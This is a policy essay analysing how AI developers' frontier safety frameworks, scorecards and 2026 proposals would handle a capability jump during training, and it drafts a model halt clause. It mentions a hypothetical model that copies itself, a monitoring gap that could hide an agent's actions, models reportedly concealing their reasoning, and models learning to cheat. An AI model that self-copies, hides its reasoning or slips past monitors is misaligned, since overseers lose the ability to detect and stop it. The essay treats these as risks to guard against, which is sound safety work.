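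The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, the nonprofit that argued for shorter intervals between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies include smaller developers such as Magic, an American coding start-up, and G42, from Abu Dhabi.

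On each criterion, a company gets 0 percent if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 100 percent if it meets the highest standard, or one of five values in between. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for risk governance, another did the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published quotations and reasons for their scores, so readers can dispute individual scores.

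Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18 percent. This ranking is a poor guide to what would happen on day 40, because the four criteria in the table below make up only about 8 percent of the overall score under the study's weights. If OpenAI adopted the best testing schedule of any company, its score would rise by little more than one point.

| Company | Overall | Testing schedule | Checks that safeguards still work | Halt policy | Incident procedure |
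|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
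| Naver | 10% | 90% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

In the safeguards column, a company scores well if it keeps checking that its protections meet minimum levels, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse. The criterion's full name calls these levels thresholds that "will not be crossed unnoticed", which is easy to misread as a reference to capabilities. The score doesn't measure whether the company would notice that a model had become more capable.

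The testing schedule is closer to that question, but a company can get a perfect score and still go a long time without testing. Anthropic earned its 100 percent by promising tests both after a fixed time and after a fixed rise in effective compute. In the example run, that schedule could leave the model untested for 60 days after the crossing. Microsoft got 75 percent for promising to retest its models at least every six months, which is longer than the entire example run. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

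Anthropic's score is also out of date. It belongs to version 2.2 of the company's policy, and the current version has no testing interval.

No company scored above 50 percent for its halt policy. For full marks, a company would have to promise to pause development or deployment whenever it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. It would also have to explain how it would withdraw a released model and how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and the last of these requirements is the hardest to meet after a sudden jump.

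Nvidia got the highest score for its incident procedure because it promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Drills are the only practice here that could let a company measure its response time before a real incident. But Nvidia isn't among the five companies the study treats as leading in capability. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside that group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

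Seven of the twelve frameworks include little or nothing about how fine-tuning or better tools could make a model more capable after its assessment, although this is one of the cheapest ways to cause a jump. Nine scored zero for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance, and the other three scored 10 percent at most. A company might therefore miss a jump because it has no test for the ability that improved.

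Revisions have also removed promises about speed. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations. By August, it had changed the wording in its framework to "may notify".

All these scores are based on documents, so a low one doesn't mean that a company is slow. OpenAI got zero for its testing schedule, yet it restricted Astra only a few days after the first worrying results. xAI, by contrast, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the response cases from 2025 and 2026, so there is no way yet to tell whether a higher score predicts a faster response.

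SaferAI also has an interest to declare, which it does. It helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### Warnings before release, and METR's objection

Bengio and colleagues looked at the field more broadly in a February 2026 report, which draws on research, company documents and contributions from more than 100 experts. They found some evidence that if-then commitments change what companies do. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

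This is encouraging, but the best-known examples come from tests before release. They show that a company will hold a product until its protections are ready, which is easier than noticing during a training run that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The evidence also comes from companies that chose to announce their findings. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard external audit exists. They cite research that found companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

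METR argues that tests before release come too late, because a model can already do harm during training and internal use, for example by sabotaging AI research. Suppose the model in the test case crosses the threshold on day 40, and the company releases it on day 131, when the safeguards are ready. The response took 91 days if counted from the crossing, but no time if counted from release, because no customer ever used the model without safeguards. The precautionary releases of 2025 look prompt mainly because the public evidence only allows counting from release.

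METR based this on reasoning about how a model could cause harm, not on measurements of any company's behavior. It compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and with the builders of nuclear technology, who have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work. The comparison is persuasive about theft but less exact about timing, because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is about to handle, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. If anything, this difference strengthens METR's case for having protections ready early.

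METR also objects to the secrecy, because a company that announces a model only at release exposes the public to risks it doesn't know about and hasn't accepted. Secrecy also makes independent checks harder. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have more capable systems internally than outside researchers can study.

Even if the tests started earlier, they could still miss important changes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were about the same as those of more reliable models. These errors are failures of reliability, not dangerous abilities, but the experiment shows that a model can change substantially after training while the scores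 that a nightly test would record stay about the same.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of documents. An independent panel of technical and governance experts assesses leading developers twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers in six areas, which MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

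The panel uses public information and material the companies supply, so it has more evidence on companies that answer more questions. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies returned the survey for the previous edition. All eight got Ds and Fs for existential safety, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said they lacked a plan for managing the superintelligence many of them were trying to build.

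In July 2026, the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28 on the underlying four-point scale, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). None of the index's six areas is response time, and the 0.38-point difference between the two companies could come from any of them. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

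In a more relevant finding, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This is easy to confirm for Anthropic from its own policy. It is more debatable for OpenAI, whose April 2025 framework still called for a halt at the Critical level, although the separate document it wrote for regulators has no such clause for training.

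The institute isn't neutral about pauses, since it organised an open letter in 2023 that called for one. But its reviewers' finding fits what the texts show, at least for Anthropic. The finding doesn't predict how companies will behave, because a company can weaken its promise to pause and still pause. A month after the index came out, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run.

### Reviews of what companies did in 2026

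*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how two companies handled models they announced in April 2026. On the TLO cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Mythos's stronger result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cybersecurity threshold.

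The comparison shows that the same ability can trigger a written commitment at one company and not at another. It is weaker evidence about which company responded better, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos even though it had no cybersecurity threshold that required this. The paper also doesn't establish when either company first saw the ability in training, so it can't show which responded faster.

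Its proposed remedy is a common minimum that would require every company to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the TLO test even once while using up to 100 million tokens. This would remove the difference between the two companies, but testers would need to make enough attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten attempts in a row about 35 percent of the time, and a company could then truthfully report that it had seen no success.

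METR and Redwood Research had a different kind of access when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026. One weakness could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI's target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes applies only after the system has flagged something, so it doesn't cover hidden actions.

But finding holes in a monitoring system doesn't show how quickly people respond to it. The account of what stopped during the August pause, and for how long, still comes from OpenAI. Axios based its report on the company's announcement and a briefing for journalists. An outside reviewer would need the test logs and dated orders to confirm the account.

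### The case for judgement

Developers have a reasonable answer to low scores for vague wording. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Karnofsky set out the company's argument that rigid rules can force burdensome measures that reduce risk very little. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. When the company announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, Axios noted that most of the existing document dated back to 2023. Staff were applying thresholds devised before anyone had built a model close to reaching them.

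Stelling and colleagues take the argument more seriously than their scores suggest. They think current frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at letting outsiders hold it to account, and discretion may suit a company that is still learning. They also credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it gave up its unilateral promise, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their wording without a clear explanation.

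The Frontier Model Forum, which Stelling and colleagues cite, shares Anthropic's worry that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But if thresholds move with the competition, each company measures its risk against the others' risk. Once one company lowers its standard, the rest can lower theirs without appearing less careful by comparison.

The record so far suggests that a company relying on judgement can act quickly once it has noticed something. The 24-hour review of Mythos and the restrictions on Astra both followed early signs of strong capability. Neither case shows that staff relying on judgement would have known when to look, which is the harder problem on day 40.

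Independent audits could make judgement easier to trust. Stelling and colleagues point out that an auditor who verifies what a company does can hold it accountable even if its public promises are loose. In the version of Anthropic's policy that they scored, the company promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could still cover response time, which is largely a matter of procedure. The reviewer could record when a test ran, when someone reported the result and when an order went out, without having to decide whether the order was wise.

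### What nobody has timed

No published study appears to have timed a developer's response to a capability that crossed its threshold during training. A company could have done such a study internally, and a published one would be easy to miss because the field changes so quickly. The most closely related work shows that many companies don't promise regular tests, that some have acted on warnings before release, and that at least one monitoring system had serious gaps. This evidence isn't enough to tell whether the developer in the test case would need two days or two months to respond.

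The assessors do agree that outsiders know too little to check, and that companies keep most of the important decisions to themselves. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because they aren't fully independent of each other. Malcolm Murray, the second author of the SaferAI study, also led a chapter of the report by Bengio and colleagues. But the companies' own texts, which readers can check directly, support both points.

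Outside analysts differ more when they rank companies, mainly because they assess different things. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Lab Watch scorecard both put Google DeepMind ahead, with AI Lab Watch scoring it 20 percent to Meta's 5. Both consider evidence beyond the framework, such as safety research.

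METR and SaferAI also disagreed about clauses on halting development. METR counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting and left xAI out. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10 percent for its halt policy and xAI 50 percent, the same as OpenAI. SaferAI's preference for firm wording explains Google DeepMind's low score, since the company says only that its response plan may include a pause. That preference doesn't explain xAI's higher score, because xAI also writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". That wording would leave xAI free to continue training on day 40.

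## How to write a commitment that holds when capability jumps

Changing "may" to "will" would improve xAI's clause, but it wouldn't help if the developer tests too late or hasn't decided who gives the order. In autumn 2026, leading companies and their critics proposed larger changes. The general reason for these changes, which Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that capabilities should grow slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up.

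### Permission before training

Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them that way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply safety cases to frontier RL runs. Before a run starts or continues, its team would argue in writing that the alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough.

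卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how a training run is reviewed. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case for the run, and the training team has to answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice-president then read the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

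These rules would mainly make the decision faster. Under Anthropic's policy, training continues while two executives disagree, but under OpenAI's vetoes a disagreement would stop it. If each of the three reviewers independently had a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5 percent of the time. But if each wrongly rejected 5 percent of sound cases, together they would block about 14 percent of sound runs. Senior colleagues at one company probably share blind spots, so both figures are likely too high.

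凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice and expected to change them, so they were not yet rules in force. OpenAI gave a partial update in November.

| Rule | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety cases in some form | In use, by OpenAI's account |
| A safety review before a model moves to the next stage | Required, by OpenAI's account |
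| Written dissent, individual vetoes, automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Recommended in September; OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed publicly that all three are in force |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | An aim |

In the test case, the result on day 41 might not stop the run even if all of this were in force. The guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run when someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case. But the model copied itself only inside the sealed environment, so a safety case that relied on that environment would still be valid. Developers could address this by listing in each safety case the abilities they assume the model lacks.

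The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, so staff use from day 41 would depend on the separate stage review. The main drawback is delay. A week of review costs $42 million if the example run's chips sit idle, and much less if the team writes its case while the chips finish another job.

### A wait before the model helps build its successor

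On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable. For legislation, he proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. He wants to slow the feedback in which AI helps improve AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

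A waiting period gives the developer longer to detect and assess a jump before that jump can speed up the next one, though it doesn't shorten any part of the response time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. He expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These estimates are medians with wide ranges, and Lifland favours a much longer slowdown.

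During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the new model's improvement over it. That loss could still be large at a company where Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

In the example run, Anthropic's clock would start on day 100, when training ends, so the rule would have no effect on day 40. How the rule would apply to a model that the company updates every day and never finishes is also unclear. A better rule would let researchers use a version to improve future models only once it is at least 14 days old. The day-36 version would then become available on day 50, three days before the experts report on it. A 60-day minimum would give the experts plenty of time.

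Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety work from the wait, which is sensible because a developer may need its newest model to test its safeguards. But Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, as Tech Trenches objects, and the line between safety and capability work is blurred. For example, OpenAI's guidelines treat fixing faulty RL environments as a way to stop models from learning to cheat, but better environments can also make a model more capable. The exemption would be easier to trust if outsiders could read a log of the exempt work.

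### Limits on capability that every developer shares

Amodei's essay proposes limiting how fast a new model can speed up research. Altman and Brockman's, published a few hours later, proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI would raise its limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

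A shared threshold could speed up the decision, because nobody on day 41 could argue that a rival was free to continue. It would help less with detection, because perplexity could miss the rise in the test case. The other evaluations OpenAI would use alongside perplexity would then have to detect the jump.

OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The model in the test case could be easy to monitor and still be able to copy itself to another server, so it might meet these criteria.

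The essay gives no figure for any threshold, and InfoCom notes that it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. For now, the proposal is a starting point for negotiation, and a developer couldn't apply it to a training run.

### One developer's finding, several pauses

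In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. The developers study the dangerous capability, add precautions and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law.

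Coordinated pausing prevents much of the competitive loss that makes executives hesitate to stop training. In the test case, a 21-day halt shrinks a 60-day lead to 39 days if the rival keeps training, but leaves it at 60 if both stop. The other developers also learn what to look for in their own models.

False alarms do more harm, however, when one alarm stops every company. Suppose five developers each run five kinds of nightly test, and each test has a 0.5 percent chance of a confirmed false alarm over 100 days. The chance of at least one false alarm stopping all five companies is about 12 percent. Companies that are behind may also welcome any alarm that stops the leader, while the leader has a reason not to disclose a worrying result. A shared auditor would reduce both problems, but only if it saw the original test results.

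Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption before addressing safety. Both may be right, because companies can probably share many safety methods and adopt similar tests without much legal risk, but a binding agreement to stop training is harder to defend without an exemption.

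Two efforts in 2026 came closer to such an agreement. An appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Neither appears to have produced a joint pause so far.

### Outside evaluators and government power

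An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company, with an office, a badge and a company laptop. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could examine training as well as finished models, and could publish their findings within some limits for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

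On day 41, an evaluator with full access could read the test result within hours and check whether the tests were any good. This could shorten both detection and determination, and it would be riskier for executives to hold back the result. But the evaluator couldn't stop the run. Access is also incomplete in practice because companies want to protect their intellectual property, as thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

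Amodei's outline for legislation would let the government block internal training as well as releases if they posed an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions. Such a process takes time. If it began on day 41 and took 30 days, the run would use another 30 percent of its computation before the order came on day 71. A short emergency stop while officials reviewed the evidence would solve this, though an agency could misuse it. Lifland expects disputed judgements under any such system but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

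Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry-funded, government-backed standards body. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, it would receive models up to 30 days before release, so its review could not start any earlier than that.

### A model clause

A developer can write a better halt clause without waiting for legislation or an industry agreement. The draft below has an early warning and a stopping point, much like the separate "pre-hazard" and "hazardous" thresholds in the template from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The figures are for self-copying in the test case, and every other ability on the developer's list would need its own test.

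1. Testing: every night, the developer gives the newest version 30 attempts. Staff may not use a version until it has a clean result. If a result is missing, training stops until the developer has it.
2. Warning: after any success, the developer runs 300 fresh attempts on the same version within a day. Two successes confirm the warning. Until experts clear it, staff may not use newer versions, engineers work on the safeguards, and each new version gets 300 attempts.
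3. Trigger: training stops if a version succeeds 20 times in 300, or if 14 days pass after a confirmed warning and experts haven't shown that the newest version is below the threshold. It may continue only if tests have already shown that the safeguards for that ability work.
4. Scope: the developer stops training the model and any other model that learns from its outputs. It locks away all versions saved since the last clean result, except for tests and safety work in a sealed environment.
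5. Deadline and decision-maker: the safety officer on duty stops the run within an hour of the trigger, and nobody may overrule the order. If the officer doesn't act, the training software stops the run.
6. Resuming: the chief executive, the head of safety and an outside evaluator must each agree in writing that tests show the safeguards work. A plan to build them is not enough.
7. Rivals: for the first 14 days, a competitor's progress is not a reason to resume. After that, the board may resume without meeting condition 6, but only after publishing its reasons.
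8. Changes: a revised clause applies only to runs that start after the developer publishes it.

One person can stop the run, but restarting it normally takes three people. The stopping point is 20 successes in 300 attempts because a model exactly at the threshold would average 30 and get at least 20 about 98 percent of the time.

The developer should put this clause in the framework that state law requires it to follow, not in a second document like OpenAI's. thezvi points out that Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for California's law.

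### The clause on day 40

If the model's success rate rises from 1 to 10 percent between day 33 and day 40, the clause would probably work as follows.

| Day | Typical test result | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | One success in 30 | Run 300 fresh attempts |
| 37 | 8 successes in 300 on the day-36 version | Keep staff on the day-35 version and start work on safeguards |
| 39 | 16 in 300 on the day-38 version | Continue testing; training may continue |
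| 40 | 22 in 300 on the day-39 version | Stop training |
| 41 | 30 in 300 on the day-40 version, if training has continued | Stop training |

The developer has about a 70 percent chance of stopping by day 40 and would almost certainly stop by day 41. The version planned for staff on day 41 never goes into use. If the halt lasts 22 days, as OpenAI's hold on its large run did after the finding about Astra, idle chips cost at most $132 million.

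If the whole rise happens on day 40, the nightly test will probably trigger the alarm that night, and the follow-up attempts stop the run on day 41. By then the model is already above the threshold, so the developer has several dangerous checkpoints to protect and has had no advance time to prepare the safeguards.

### A jump that no test reveals

If the model can copy itself only with a scaffold that the testers haven't tried, every nightly result is clean and the clause never applies. Staff get their first hint on day 55, as they would have without the clause. The same happens if the ability isn't on the developer's list or the model hides it. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that some researchers at leading companies doubt they can reliably monitor their most advanced models, some of which have reportedly shown signs of concealing their reasoning.

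An if-then commitment takes effect only when someone notices that its condition has been met. Better wording can't change that, so the developer also needs some precautions that apply whatever the tests show. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, which would protect against an undetected ability to attack other computers. Strong security for the weights from the start would also help protect against capabilities that tests miss.

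Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. A cap would slow the next jump even if nobody had noticed the last one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules could come before an international agreement. But a cap would also slow harmless research, and its size would be as open to dispute as any threshold.

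Requiring versions to reach a minimum age before internal use also works without detecting a jump, but it could delay the first signs of one. In the test case, staff start using the day-40 version on day 41 and find the first odd log two weeks later. If all staff had to wait until a version was 14 days old, they would start on day 54 and might not find the log until day 68, so training would continue for 13 more days before anyone had a reason to investigate. Letting a small group use each new version sooner under close monitoring could preserve some of the early warning, though the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows how much a small group can miss.

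The clause also needs an incident rule for day 55, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alert. Without one, the developer could have strong evidence from the agent's behaviour but no obligation to act, because the nightly scores had shown no problem.

### Needless halts and careless rivals

Karnofsky's objection to rigid rules applies to this clause, since a developer might have to stop a run that was never dangerous. A faulty scoring program or a badly chosen threshold is more likely to cause this than bad luck, because a safe model that succeeds once in 3,000 attempts would almost never reach 20 successes in 300. If the developer has safeguards ready before training, it doesn't have to stop at all. Otherwise, idle chips could cost it up to $84 million during the 14 days before it may consider its rivals.

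The objection is stronger for biological weapons. Leading models already pass most quick tests, so the warning would be permanent, and slow studies could rarely clear it within 14 days. In practice, the developer would need working safeguards before it started training. That seems reasonable for the largest companies, which already use such safeguards, but it could keep smaller ones out.

A rigid trigger can also bias the test. Staff who can't argue about a result of 20 successes may still choose prompts that produce 15, perhaps without meaning to. An outside evaluator should therefore choose some of the prompts and scaffolds, and be able to add more during the run.

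The other main objection is that a company that limits itself helps rivals that don't. How strong this objection is depends on the company's lead. A developer with a 60-day lead still has 46 days left after a 14-day halt, and its board can then decide in public whether competition justifies resuming. If the lead is only ten days, the same halt could put a less careful company ahead. In that case the objection is hard to answer, and a joint pause would be better than a unilateral one. Still, a company that close to its rivals should know this before day 0, and could build safeguards before the run.

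David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, doubts that rules are enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him arguing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and examine the companies' culture. thezvi agrees that people determined to get around a rule will manage it. An automatic stop leaves them fewer ways to do so, but the company still writes the list of abilities and runs most of the tests.

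A developer can hold a drill to find out whether its staff would follow the clause. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the safety drills in OpenAI's 2023 framework as a way to test the company's culture. For this clause, an organiser could pick an ordinary night, insert a false result of 30 successes without warning the staff on duty, and record when someone reads it, who they call and when training stops. The run would lose little work if it resumed from its latest checkpoint, and the company would know how long determination and decision took.
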